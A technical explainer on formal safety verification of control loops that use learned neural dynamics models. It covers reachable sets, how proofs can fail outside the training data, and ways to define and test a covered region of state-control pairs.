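# Keeping verified trajectories inside the training data of a learned dynamics model

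## Learned plant models and proofs that pass through unsampled states

Control engineers call the physical system being controlled, such as a car, a drone or a robot arm, the *plant*. A *controller* takes the plant's state (for a car, perhaps its position, heading and speed) and outputs a control, such as a steering angle. The plant and controller form a *closed loop*, because each control changes the state and the new state determines the next control. Safety verification means trying to prove, before anyone switches the system on, that the closed loop will avoid unsafe states from every starting state in a given range.

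Such a proof needs a mathematical description of the plant. Engineers can derive one from mechanics for a pendulum, but often cannot for a robot that pushes objects across a table. In that case, they record the plant in motion and fit a neural network to the recordings. *Efficient Neural Hybrid System Learning and Transition System Abstraction for Dynamical Systems* (Yang, Mo and Xiang, 2024) describes the usual method. Each record pairs a state and a control with the next state, and training adjusts the network's weights until its predictions are close to the recorded next states. The trained network is a *learned dynamics model*, which takes the current state and control and returns a predicted next state.

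A network trained as a plant model returns a next state for any input, including states and controls missing from its training data. A proof about the closed loop can therefore pass through such states without any warning from the verification software.

### Reachable sets and the reach-avoid problem

A simulation follows one trajectory from one starting state, and no number of simulations covers a continuous range of starts. Reachability analysis follows all of them together. Althoff, Frehse and Girard define it as computing the set of states that a system can reach from all initial states and for all admissible inputs and parameters. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, write the closed loop in discrete time as

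x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))),

where f is the plant or its model, π is the controller, and either or both may be neural networks. If R(t) is the set of states the loop can be in at step t, then R(t+1) consists of f(x, π(x)) for every x in R(t). The sequence starts from a chosen initial set R(0), and each member of it is a *reachable set*.

Engineers usually want to prove that these sets satisfy a *reach-avoid* property. *Verification in the Loop* (2021) defines this to mean that a trajectory must never enter an unsafe set and must reach a goal set within a finite time. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) turns this into a check that the last reachable set lies inside the goal and that no reachable set at any step touches the states to be avoided.

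Exact reachable sets are seldom practical to compute. Even for a single network built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z, exact verification is NP-complete, as Chaudhury and colleagues note. Verifiers therefore compute an *over-approximation*, a simpler set, often a box, that is guaranteed to contain the exact reachable set and is usually larger. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, the exact set contains none either, so a safety proof for the over-approximation also holds for the loop.

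The drawback is that a verifier may fail to prove something true. Chaudhury and colleagues give the example of a wheeled vehicle whose sampled trajectories all avoid the obstacles, but whose computed boxes overlap one, so no proof is possible without a more computationally demanding calculation. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a more severe failure by the tool CORA in that year's round of an annual comparison of verification tools. Simulations of a spacecraft docking manoeuvre looked stable, but the computed set grew explosively over time, and CORA returned "unknown".

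These failures are annoying but harmless, because they only leave the engineer without a proof. Verification researchers call a method "sound" if it never declares an unsafe loop safe, even if it sometimes fails to prove that a safe loop is safe. Soundness is defined relative to f, so if f is a learned dynamics model, it guarantees that the computed boxes are valid for the network, but not that the network matches the plant.

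### How a verifier computes the next set

Suppose the controller and the dynamics model are both networks, and the current set is a box of states. The simplest way to bound the next state is interval arithmetic, which computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer. Applying it to the controller gives a box of possible controls. Applying it to the dynamics model, with the boxes of states and controls as inputs, gives a box that contains every possible next state. This box becomes the set of states for the next step.

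Treating the two networks separately loses information. Suppose the plant is x + u, the controller is u = −0.5x, and states lie between −1 and 1. The controls then lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and adding the two ranges gives next states anywhere from −1.5 to 1.5. But the loop computes 0.5x, so the next states always lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The summed range is too wide because it doesn't account for a large state always coming with a control of the opposite sign.

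Better methods keep track of such dependence. CROWN, the one that Chaudhury and colleagues use, bounds each elementary operation above and below by affine functions that are valid over that operation's range of inputs. For example, if a ReLU unit's input z lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the line 0.5z + 0.25 is never below the unit's output. CROWN combines these bounds into affine bounds on the whole computation, and only then computes their extremes over the starting box. An engineer can apply it one step at a time, T times, or once to a long network made of T copies of the loop. The second option tends to give tighter sets but takes more computation.

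The calculation uses the weights and activation functions of the two networks, the current box, and the goal and unsafe sets. It does not use the recordings in the training data, so deleting them after training would not change any later proof. The calculation treats a box that has moved far from any recorded behavior of the plant the same way as any other box.

Outside the training data, the network also does nothing unusual that would show up in the bounds. For ReLU networks trained by gradient descent, *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) reports that predictions become linear almost immediately outside the range of the training data, along any direction from the origin, and proves that two-layer networks converge to a linear function. The slope depends on the training data and the direction, and the plant's behavior in that region does not affect it. *Exactness at Inference* (2026)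 cautions that this result does not transfer automatically to the smooth activation functions many networks use. GELU, for example, flattens out on one side and grows on the other, but the measured GELU network diverged on both sides.

Linear behaviour is easy for a verifier to handle. Where no ReLU unit switches between its two branches, the affine bounds are exact, so the computed sets can get tighter even as the model becomes less trustworthy.

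### A proof that is true of the model and false of the plant

A one-dimensional example is enough to show the failure in full. Let the learned model, with the controller already substituted in, be

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t).

Two ReLU units suffice to build it, since 1.2·max(0, x) − 1.2·max(0, −x) equals 1.2x everywhere. The recordings cover the states from −1 to 1. The loop may start anywhere in [−0.5, 0.5], and the unsafe set is every x of 2 or more. (There is no goal set, so this is only the "avoid" half of a reach-avoid problem.)

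Interval arithmetic is exact here. From [−0.5, 0.5], each of the two units outputs a value between 0 and 0.5, so the next set is [−0.6, 0.6]. Each further step multiplies the endpoints by 1.2. The largest state is 1.79 after seven steps, which is below 2, and 2.15 after eight. The verifier therefore proves seven steps safe.

Now let the plant agree perfectly with the model on [−1, 1], and below −1 as well, but follow

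x(t+1) = 1.2 + 3(x(t) − 1)

above 1. The two formulas meet at x = 1, so the plant has no jump there. It just becomes more sensitive, a little as a tyre does when it starts to slide. The largest states evolve as follows.

| Step | Largest state, model | Largest state, plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| 3 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| 4 | 1.037 | 1.037 |
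| 5 | 1.244 | 1.310 |
| 6 | 1.493 | 2.131 |
| 7 | 1.792 | 4.594 |

The set leaves the training data at step 4. The value for step 4 is still correct because the model predicted it from 0.864, a state inside the data. The first error comes at step 5, the first prediction made from a state outside the data, and it is only 0.066. At step 6 the true state is 2.131, which is inside the unsafe set, but according to the proof every state at that step is below 1.5.

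More careful testing on the same data would not have helped. The plant is the model plus one more ReLU unit, 1.8·max(0, x − 1), which outputs zero at every recorded state. Both networks therefore fit the recordings with no error, and both would pass any test on held-out recordings from the same range. Yet a verifier proves one of them safe for seven steps and finds that the other becomes unsafe at step 6. Training could produce either network, and the recordings don't show which one is correct for x above 1.

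Running the real plant can reveal the problem, but not reliably. Only starts above about 0.493, or 0.7% of the initial interval, reach the unsafe set by step 6. If the starts are drawn evenly, a hundred random six-step runs miss all of them about half the time. By step 7, all starts above 0.411, or 8.9% of the interval, reach the unsafe set. The plant could also have become *less* sensitive above 1, in which case the seven-step claim would have been true by luck.

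### What current verifiers guarantee

Verifying a neural network in place of a plant is not new. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) describes earlier work that encoded a neural agent and its surroundings as one optimisation problem with linear constraints. A nonlinear plant could be included once a neural network had approximated it, to any desired precision. This poses relatively few problems if the engineer has the plant's equations, because they can be sampled wherever a trajectory might go. Recordings of a physical system provide samples only from the states it happened to visit.

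Much of the field still works with known equations. Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on 12 benchmarks in 2026. In every benchmark, the neural network is the controller and the plant is given by explicit equations. Good results on these benchmarks are evidence of how well the tools handle networks in a control loop, but they have little bearing on learned plants.

When the plant is learned, the guarantees apply to the learned model, and the papers generally make this clear. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, trained controllers that they could prove safe for 80 steps of lane following, 50 steps of flying a drone around obstacles in two dimensions, and 15 steps of doing so in three dimensions. They assume that the plant is a ReLU network and "is known for verification purposes". Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in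 *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, guarantee safety for all time, again for the network, over a box of states that they fix in advance without considering where the data lay. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, state that their guarantees "are with respect to the learned dynamics". Yang and colleagues come closest to addressing data coverage. They restrict their model to a "working zone" in which they assume the data are adequate, but their method does not test whether the data fill it.

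Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, go further by making a claim about the true system. They observe that a policy whose predicted states avoid the unsafe set is safe only "modulo the predictive uncertainty" of the model, so they measure that uncertainty. They run the controller on the real dynamics from randomly drawn starts, compare the trajectories with the model's predictions, and widen the predicted sets by a margin that 90% of trajectories stay within. This technique, conformal prediction, makes no assumption about the form of the dynamics. It works here because the calibration runs go wherever the controller takes the plant, including states missing from the original recordings.

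The resulting guarantee, however, is a lower bound on the probability that a run is safe when its start is drawn from the same distribution. With the settings that Ma and colleagues used, this bound cannot exceed about 0.83, even if all 2,000 test starts pass. The plant in the example is safe for seven steps from 91% of its starts, if they are drawn uniformly, so a bound of 0.83 would be true for it, but the claim that every start in [−0.5, 0.5] is safe is false. The guarantee an engineer needs depends on the application, but anyone who needs a proof for every start has to deal with the unsampled states directly.

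*Reduced-Order Models* (2026), which compares learned models with older simplified models from engineering, poses the practical question "what happens when the model is wrong, and will we know beforehand?" In the example, writing down the interval [−1, 1] and comparing the states with it would have been enough to give a warning at step 4, when the largest state passed 1.

Doing this in general requires first defining a *covered region*, an explicit set of states and controls that the verifier can use to approximate where the data are. An interval is enough in one dimension with evenly spread recordings, but the choice is much harder in twelve dimensions with uneven recordings. The verifier must then require every trajectory to stay in that region, which would cut the proof above from seven steps to three. Even inside the region, the model may differ from the plant. The example assumed that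 they agree on [−1, 1], which no finite set of recordings can establish.

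## What it means to be inside the training data

Each input in the training data is a pair z = (x, u) of a state and a control. In the example with the interval [−1, 1], the controller was already part of the model, so the state alone determined the input. When a model has to work with different controllers, being "inside the training data" is a property of the pair z. Engineers and statisticians use the phrase for several different sets of pairs.

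### Support, sample, density level set and covered region

The recordings come from some process, such as a person driving, a controller running or a random sequence of motor commands. Suppose this process draws pairs from a probability distribution. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) defines the *support* of a distribution as the set of points z for which every ball around z, however small, has positive probability. If the distribution has a density p, the support is the set where p is not zero, together with the boundary of that set. *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2014) proves that the support has probability one, so the process produces a pair outside it with probability zero.

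The support is a poor guide to where a model is reliable, because it includes every point that has any probability nearby, however little. If an engineer adds Gaussian noise to the controls while recording, the support includes every control, even those so extreme that the process would not come close to them in a century of running.

The *finite sample* is the list of N pairs that the process produced. It is the only one of these sets that the engineer has, but a verifier can't use it directly because it has no volume. If the distribution has a density, a new trajectory will almost surely never hit a recorded pair exactly.

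A *density level set* contains every z with p(z) ≥ τ, for some threshold τ. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) uses this set, applied to state-action pairs, to define "in-distribution". An engineer can choose τ so that the set holds a given share of the probability, say 95%, which cuts off the Gaussian tails. However, the density p is still unknown, and estimating it introduces further errors.

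The *covered region* D is an explicit set of pairs that the engineer chooses and the verifier can check. In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) keep the recordings on which the model's training error is at most the mean error plus a chosen multiple of the standard deviation, and define D as the union of balls of radius r around those recordings. In *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021) put a ball around every recording. Statisticians have long used a union of small balls to estimate the support of a distribution, according to *Methods for Estimation of Convex Sets* (2017).

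If D extends beyond the support, the verifier may accept a trajectory through pairs where nothing constrains the model. Leaving out part of the support is harmless by comparison, because the verifier may then only fail to prove something true. Statistical guarantees mostly concern how much D leaves out. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Support Set Estimation with Christoffel Functions* (Devonport, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proves that, with a chosen confidence, its estimated set misses at most a chosen fraction of the probability. The set of all pairs would also meet that guarantee, so the paper separately looks for sets of low volume.

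### Familiar states with unfamiliar controls

Take the plant x + u and the controller u = −0.5x from the interval arithmetic example. An engineer records the plant while this controller runs, in states from −1 to 1, and fits a model of the form x' = ax + bu, where x' is the next state. The true values, a = 1 and b = 1, fit every recording. So does

x' = (a + 0.5c)x + (b + c)u

for every number c. Substituting u = −0.5x gives 0.5cx − 0.5cx, so the two terms with c in them cancel and x' = 0.5x remains. More recordings under the same controller would not help, however many the engineer made and however accurate they were.

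A second controller, u = −0.8x, exposes the difference. The table shows the predicted next state from x = 1.

| c | Model | Next state, u = −0.5x | Next state, u = −0.8x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the plant) | x + u | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| −1.2 | 0.4x − 0.2u | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2x + 3u | 0.5 | −0.40 |
| −4 | −x − 3u | 0.5 | 1.40 |

The second controller gives x' = (0.2 − 0.3c)x, so the next state from x = 1 can be any number, depending on c. The model with c = 0 predicts states of 0.2, 0.04 and so on from a start at 1. These stay in the recorded interval, so a check on states alone passes at every step. If the real plant had c = −4, the same recordings would have produced the same check and proof, but the real state would have left the interval on the first step and grown by 40% at each step after that.

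Training does not favour the right c. Each gradient step changes the weights a and b in proportion to the recorded x and u, so the weights can only move along the direction (1, −0.5). *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that in linear models generally, the component of the weights orthogonal to every recorded input keeps its initial value. Gradient descent from zero weights therefore arrives at 0.4x − 0.2u, the second row of the table. This model fits the recordings perfectly but gets the sign of the control's effect wrong.

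The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, point out that under u = Kx, the plant x' = Ax + Bu is indistinguishable from one with matrices A − ΔK and B + Δ, for any matrix Δ. Van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019), in *Data informativity*, give the exact condition for avoiding this ambiguity when the plant is linear and the data have no noise. If each column of a matrix holds a recorded state with its control below it, the recordings determine the plant if and only if the rank of the matrix equals the number of state variables plus the number of control variables. In the one-dimensional example, that sum is 2, but the row of controls is −0.5 times the row of states, so the rank is 1.

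### Verifying a controller that did not collect the data

If the controller that made the recordings computes its control from the state alone, the verifier only has to check that the data cover each state, because the controller will apply the same control there as it did in the recordings. For any other controller π, the verifier has to check at every step that the pair (x, π(x)) lies in D.

How much can the old recordings establish about a new controller? Van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2023), in *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control*, answer with a strict rule: the data establish a property only if every system consistent with them has it. Apply this to stability, meaning here that the state shrinks towards zero. Under u = kx, the models in the example give

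x' = (1 + k + c(0.5 + k))x.

The factor in front of x has to lie between −1 and 1 for every c, which happens only if k = −0.5. So the only linear controller that the recordings show to be stable is the one used to make them.

Finding a stabilising controller does not require identifying the plant. In a two-dimensional example from van Waarde and colleagues, there are only two recordings, a control of −1 at the state (1, 0) and a control of −1 at (0.5, 1). A family of plants with two free parameters fits both recordings, but u = −x₁ − 0.5x₂ is the only linear controller that stabilises every plant in the family. At both recorded states it outputs −1, the same as the recorded control.

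The usual way to support other controllers is to disturb the control while recording. Ramadan, Toler and Anitescu (2024), in *Data-conforming data-driven control*, assume that the data are recorded with a stabilising controller plus a varying probing signal. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) proves that a rich enough probing signal removes the ambiguity for a class of linear systems, and that a controller of high enough order or delay removes it without a probing signal. Prior knowledge can also remove the ambiguity. *Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System* (2026) notes that if the effect of the control is already known, recordings of a linear plant need only vary in every state direction. In the example, knowing that b = 1 forces c to be zero.

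With a linear model, one accurate recording off the line u = −0.5x determines c everywhere. This is not true of a neural network. Suppose the engineer adds disturbances of up to 0.1 to the controls, so that the recordings fill the band where |u + 0.5x| ≤ 0.1. A ReLU network can fit these recordings and still contain any multiple of max(0, |u + 0.5x| − 0.1), which is zero throughout the band. The controller u = −0.8x differs from the old one by 0.3|x|, so it stays inside the band only while x is between −1/3 and 1/3, which is a third of the interval from −1 to 1 that the recordings cover.

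Ramadan and colleagues warn that a linear model may fit the recorded data well, but connecting a new controller can move the plant to state-control pairs where the approximation no longer holds. They therefore penalise controllers whose joint distribution of states and controls would differ too much from that of the data. The penalty discourages departures from the data but does not prove that none occur.

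### Epistemic uncertainty and written operating limits

*Epistemic uncertainty* is doubt that comes from missing knowledge rather than from randomness in the plant. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes a simple version for noise-free data, in which the uncertainty at z is the range of predictions there from all models in some chosen class that match every recording. In the example, the models for different c agree on the line and can predict anything off it.

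This seems close to asking whether z is covered, but the answer also depends on the class of models. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which every linear classifier consistent with the data gives a new point the same label, but quadratic classifiers consistent with the same data disagree. An engineer who knew that a plant was linear could be certain about its behaviour far from any recorded data. Uncertainty can also remain inside the training data. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) lists several separate sources of epistemic uncertainty. One is doubt about whether the input lies where the training data are informative, which is a matter of coverage. The others it lists, which are not about coverage, are random variation in training, the limited sample and a wrong choice of model class.

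People often train several networks and treat their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Young shows that this can fail badly when the training data don't cover the input of interest. In the test problem, the input is 0 or 1 and all the training data are at 0. A hidden coin flip influences the outcome at 1 but has no effect at 0, so more data at 0 never reduce the uncertainty at 1, although observations at 1 quickly do. The correct uncertainty stays at 0.368 on the scale used, but the disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end.

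That collapse occurs when the networks all converge on the same best hedged forecast. Networks fitted once to a single data set behave differently. In the linear case, Young finds that their disagreement just reflects the spread of their initial weights. Ten copies of the earlier linear model, all started from zero, would agree exactly on 0.4x − 0.2u, so agreement can't replace checking where the recordings are.

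An *operating domain* is the set of conditions in which designers require a product to work. For a warehouse robot, these might be speeds of up to 2 metres per second, loads of up to 20 kilograms, and dry floors. Unlike D, it can be written before any data is recorded. It often leaves out the controls, and may include conditions that are not part of the model's state, such as the wetness of the floor. Engineers can still compare it with D to see what to record next, which is any part of the operating domain that lies outside D.

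### Four awkward data sets

Suppose first that the recorded states run from −1 to −0.3 and from 0.3 to 1, with a *hole* between them, because the robot always steered around something. The support and any density level set leave the hole out. Balls of radius 0.1 leave out most of it, from −0.2 to 0.2, but balls of radius 0.3 cover it all. The convex hull also includes the hole, as does any method that uses only the smallest and largest recorded values. Leaving the hole out makes sense for a neural network, since three ReLU units can make a bump that is zero everywhere except in the hole. The operating domain would probably include the hole, which is a good reason not to use that domain as D.

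Data on a *thin curved surface* are common, because any fixed nonlinear controller produces them. Its recordings all satisfy u = π(x), and this surface has no volume in the space of pairs (x, u). The data therefore have no ordinary density p, and the level set is undefined. Software that returns a density anyway has added some thickness to the surface. For example, the method of Devonport and colleagues inverts a matrix computed from the recordings, which can become singular when they all lie on one polynomial surface. Adding a small constant to the matrix's diagonal makes the inversion possible, but the estimated region's width across the surface then depends on that constant.

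Here the support correctly includes only the surface, while a union of balls includes a tube around it. The recordings contain no data off the surface to test the model there, so the tube's radius has to be based on an assumption about the plant. In the linear example, moving the control 0.1 away from the line makes the predictions for c = 0 and c = −4 differ by 0.4.

The definitions differ on whether to include a recording that is far from all the others. It almost surely lies in the support, because the support has probability one, but a level set that holds 95% of the probability will usually exclude it. The balls of Chou and colleagues include it, and the filter of Knuth and colleagues will not remove it if the network fits it well. The recording is as good as any other if the plant is deterministic and the sensors are accurate, but it is not evidence if it might be a sensor fault. An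 engineer who can't tell should probably leave it out, since isolated covered pairs are of little use to a proof when most trajectories would have to cross uncovered pairs to reach them. One way to exclude such recordings is to require several others nearby, using the distance to the k-th nearest one. *Level Sets Based Distances for Probability Measures and Ensembles with Applications* (2015) gives this distance as an example of a measure of sparsity.

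The last case is a region that the plant visits often, but always in one direction of motion. For example, a block with velocity v and control input u slides along a track with friction. Because friction opposes the motion, the block's next velocity is v' = v + u − 0.1 when it moves right and v' = v + u + 0.1 when it moves left. If every recording is of the block moving right, a linear fit will use −0.1 everywhere. At v = −0.5 with u = 0, it predicts −0.6 instead of the true −0.4, as if friction sped the block up.

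These recordings look dense on a map of positions. If z includes the velocity, the support, the level set and a union of small balls all exclude most leftward motion, although a ball around a slow rightward recording can still include some leftward velocities. If z contains only position and control, none of them can exclude leftward motion. Slack in a gear is harder to handle because its effect depends on which way the motor last turned, which the engineer may not be able to determine from the current position and velocity. The engineer then has to add the missing variable to the state before any choice of D can exclude the unrecorded direction.

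## Describing the covered region as a set

The shape of the covered region D determines how closely D follows the recordings and how long a verifier takes to confirm that D contains a whole set of reachable state-control pairs.

The set of reachable pairs is usually represented as a box or a *zonotope*. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) defines a zonotope as all sums of some fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Verifiers also add a centre point. For the controller u = −0.5x on states x from −1 to 1, the smallest box containing all pairs (x, u) allows any u from −0.5 to 0.5 at every x, so it includes (1, 0.5), which the controller never produces. The zonotope with the single generator (1, −0.5) is a line segment containing exactly the pairs that occur.

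### The bounding box and the convex hull

The simplest D is the bounding box, which keeps every coordinate between its smallest and largest recorded values:

min_i z_ij ≤ z_j ≤ max_i z_ij for j = 1, …, d.

Here z_ij is coordinate j of recording i, and d is the total number of state and control variables. To test a reachable box, the verifier compares 2d pairs of numbers. The largest value of coordinate j in a zonotope with centre c and generators g₁, …, g_m is c_j + |g_1j| + … + |g_mj|, so the zonotope test is also exact and almost as quick.

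The bounding box includes a lot of empty space in its corners. If the recordings fill a round ball, that ball takes up 79% of its bounding box in two dimensions, 8% in six and 0.03% in twelve. The box also doesn't capture links between coordinates. For recordings made under u = −0.5x, it contains the points (x, u) produced by the controller u = −0.8x at every state from −0.625 to 0.625, although the recordings include that controller's input only at x = 0.

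The *convex hull* is the smallest convex set that contains every recording. Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, write it as the set of all weighted averages of the recordings:

z = λ₁z₁ + … + λ_N z_N, with every λ_i ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λ_N = 1.

Finding such weights for one point is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. The same test works for sets because the hull is convex. Every point of a box is a weighted average of the box's corners, so if all the corners are in the hull, the whole box is. However, a box in d dimensions has 2^d corners, which is 4,096 for d = 12, and a zonotope with 24 generators in twelve dimensions can have about 8.4 million.

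If the hull is given as a list of inequalities a·z ≤ b, one for each flat face, the verifier can check that a zonotope lies inside it without using the zonotope's corners. The largest value of a·z over the zonotope is a·c + |a·g₁| + … + |a·g_m|, so the verifier only needs to compute this sum for each face and check that it is at most b. Eisenbrand and colleagues note that checking containment takes polynomial time when the outer set is given as inequalities, but is NP-hard when the outer set is given as a list of points and the inner set as inequalities. Recordings are a list of points, and Maragno and colleagues warn that computing the hull explicitly takes exponential time and space.

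A test that needs less computation looks for weights that vary linearly across the zonotope. Each point of the zonotope is c + ξ₁g₁ + … + ξ_m g_m, with every ξ between −1 and 1. The whole zonotope lies in the hull if the verifier finds weights λ_i = p_i + q_i1 ξ₁ + … + q_im ξ_m on the recordings that reproduce this point, sum to one and never become negative. The weight λ_i never becomes negative if p_i ≥ |q_i1| + … + |q_im|, so the search is a single linear program. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) gives linear conditions of this kind, which are sufficient but not necessary, so the test can fail even when the zonotope lies in the hull. With a million recordings the program becomes very large, but the engineer can run it on a few thousand, because the hull of a subset lies inside the full hull.

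To keep holes like the earlier one between −0.3 and 0.3 out of D, Maragno and colleagues sort the recordings into clusters and take the union of the clusters' hulls. A yes-or-no variable for each cluster selects the hull that a point must lie in. This excludes gaps between clusters, but not a hole that a single cluster surrounds.

The hull also excludes every pair just beyond the outermost recordings. Maragno and colleagues therefore use an *enlarged hull*, which contains every pair z within a distance ε of the hull. It is still convex, so the corner test still works, and its constraints stay linear if distance is measured as the largest absolute difference in any coordinate. The added pairs beside a long edge of the hull can be far from any recording, although Maragno and colleagues describe the added pairs as lying within ε of one.

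### New samples rarely fall in the hull of old ones

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) claim in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that above about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost never lies in the convex hull of the existing data. They start from Bárány and Füredi's 1988 theorem for points drawn uniformly from a ball. As the dimension d grows, the probability that a new point falls in the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. For d = 100, this threshold is about 11 trillion points.

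Most plants have far fewer than 100 variables, so the lower-dimensional experiments matter more here. Balestriero and colleagues used a trained network to convert a million ImageNet training images to lists of features, then kept 10, 20 or 30 features chosen at random. The hull of the training images contained 90% of new images with 10 features, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. With random projections in place of the network, the shares were 81%, 48% and 22%. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification requires significant extrapolation in a 64-dimensional feature space.

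A drone model with 12 state variables and 4 rotor commands has d = 16, which is in the range where these shares fall steeply. The percentages come from images, so they won't carry over exactly to recordings of a plant. But a trajectory has to stay in D at every step. If the hull contained 90% of new pairs and the steps were independent, only about 0.5% of 50-step trajectories would stay inside. The steps aren't independent, so the real share would probably be higher, but a verifier that uses the hull as D may still reject ordinary behaviour of the controller that made the recordings.

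The number of samples the hull needs depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace containing the data. Balestriero and colleagues found that data on a one-dimensional curve winding through d dimensions still needed a number of samples exponential in d, while data in a flat four-dimensional subspace did not need more as d grew. Recordings under a linear controller lie in a flat subspace with as many dimensions as there are state variables. Under a nonlinear controller, the recordings usually lie on a surface that curves into the extra control dimensions, so the surface's lower dimension does not reduce the number of samples the hull needs.

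They conclude that lying outside the hull does not indicate poor predictions, because networks perform well on test images that are nearly all outside it. This is evidence about average accuracy on samples from the same source as the training data, but a proof also has to cover the rare pairs where the model is badly wrong. *Into the danger zone* (2026) gives conditions under which extrapolation in high dimension is provably stable, for functions whose dependence on the different variables follows a known pattern. Its class of models depends on knowing that pattern, and an engineer with only recordings usually doesn't know it.

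### The hull of inputs and outputs together

In *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, Zhu and Burer (2025) take the hull of the points (z_i, y_i), where y_i is the output recorded at input z_i. They accept a new input z only if (z, ŷ(z)) lies in this hull, where ŷ is the learned model. Every input they accept is also in the hull of the inputs z_i alone.

In their illustration, the true function is (x − 1.75)², the samples are at x = 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3, and the model is the best-fitting straight line. Minimising the line over the ordinary hull gives x = 1, where the prediction is wrong by 0.47. The extended hull excludes that point because the line at x = 1 is below every weighted average of the samples. The minimum moves to about x = 1.37, where the error is 0.14.

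Their main comparison repeats this procedure on seven standard test functions with 2 to 10 inputs. Each of the 37,800 experiments samples a function 500, 1,000 or 1,500 times, fits a random forest, a gradient-boosted model or a small neural network, minimises the fitted model over a region, and measures the prediction error at the minimum. This is a demanding test because minimisation tends to select points where the model's predictions are too low. The table gives the median error for evenly spread samples, as a fraction of the error with the bounding box. The last column gives results for the extended hull enlarged by a tenth of the input domain's diameter.

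| Function | Hull | Extended hull | Extended hull, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beale | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Griewank | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Peaks | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.88 |
| Powell | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Qing | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Quintic | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Rastrigin | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

The ordinary hull was hardly better than the box on three of the seven functions. The extended hull beat it in more than 60% of individual experiments, sometimes with an error 1,000 times smaller, but occasionally its error was up to 100 times larger. On an additional function with 20 inputs, the median error was 0.09 with the ordinary hull and 0.01 with the extended hull, both lower than with the box. So a hull can still be useful at a dimension where it would exclude many new samples.

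In some problems, lower prediction error came with a worse solution. In a small pricing model, the extended hull reduced the error in predicted demand to 0.16 of the box's, but the resulting revenue was 10.8 times further from the true optimum. These errors were also measured at a single point per experiment, whereas verification must cover every pair in D.

Suppose the recorded next states on both sides of the hole satisfy x' = 1.2x, so that the hull of the points (x, x') is a line segment. If the model has a bump in the hole, its predictions there leave the segment and the extended hull excludes those states. If instead the plant has the bump and the model does not, the predictions stay on the segment, and the extended hull includes the whole hole even though the model is wrong there.

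Containment is also harder to test, because the accepted inputs depend on the model and may not form a convex set. If they don't, checking the corners of a reachable box is not enough. A verifier could bound the inputs and predicted next states together in one zonotope, using affine bounds like those of CROWN, and test that zonotope against the hull. Zhu and Burer use their region only in optimisation, so this would combine existing methods.

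### Unions of balls and grid cells

The unions of balls used by Knuth and colleagues and Chou and colleagues can follow holes and bends. The formula is

D = {z : ‖z − z_i‖ ≤ r for at least one recording i},

up to whether the balls include their surfaces. The norm ‖·‖ adds or compares quantities in different units, such as metres and radians, so the engineer has to scale them first, and the scaling changes the region. The union wrongly includes a shell of width r around the data and wrongly excludes any gap wider than 2r in which the model happens to be right.

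It is easy to test whether a box lies inside a single ball. In the maximum norm, where distance is the largest coordinate difference, a box with centre c and half-widths h_j lies in the ball around z_i if |c_j − z_ij| + h_j ≤ r for every j. But a reachable box is often larger than any one ball, and then the balls can cover all its corners without covering the whole box. In the example with the hole, balls of radius 0.1 contain both ends of the box from −0.5 to 0.5, but not its middle.

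To prove that a set is contained in a union of N balls, the verifier has to show that no point of the set lies outside all of them. This can be as hard as checking whether a list of logical conditions joined by "or" holds in every case, a well-known problem for which no fast general method is known. To see the connection, let each coordinate of the unit cube stand for a true-or-false variable, with the lower half meaning false and the upper half true. A condition such as "A is true and C is false" then corresponds to a box, and the list holds in every case exactly when the boxes cover the cube.

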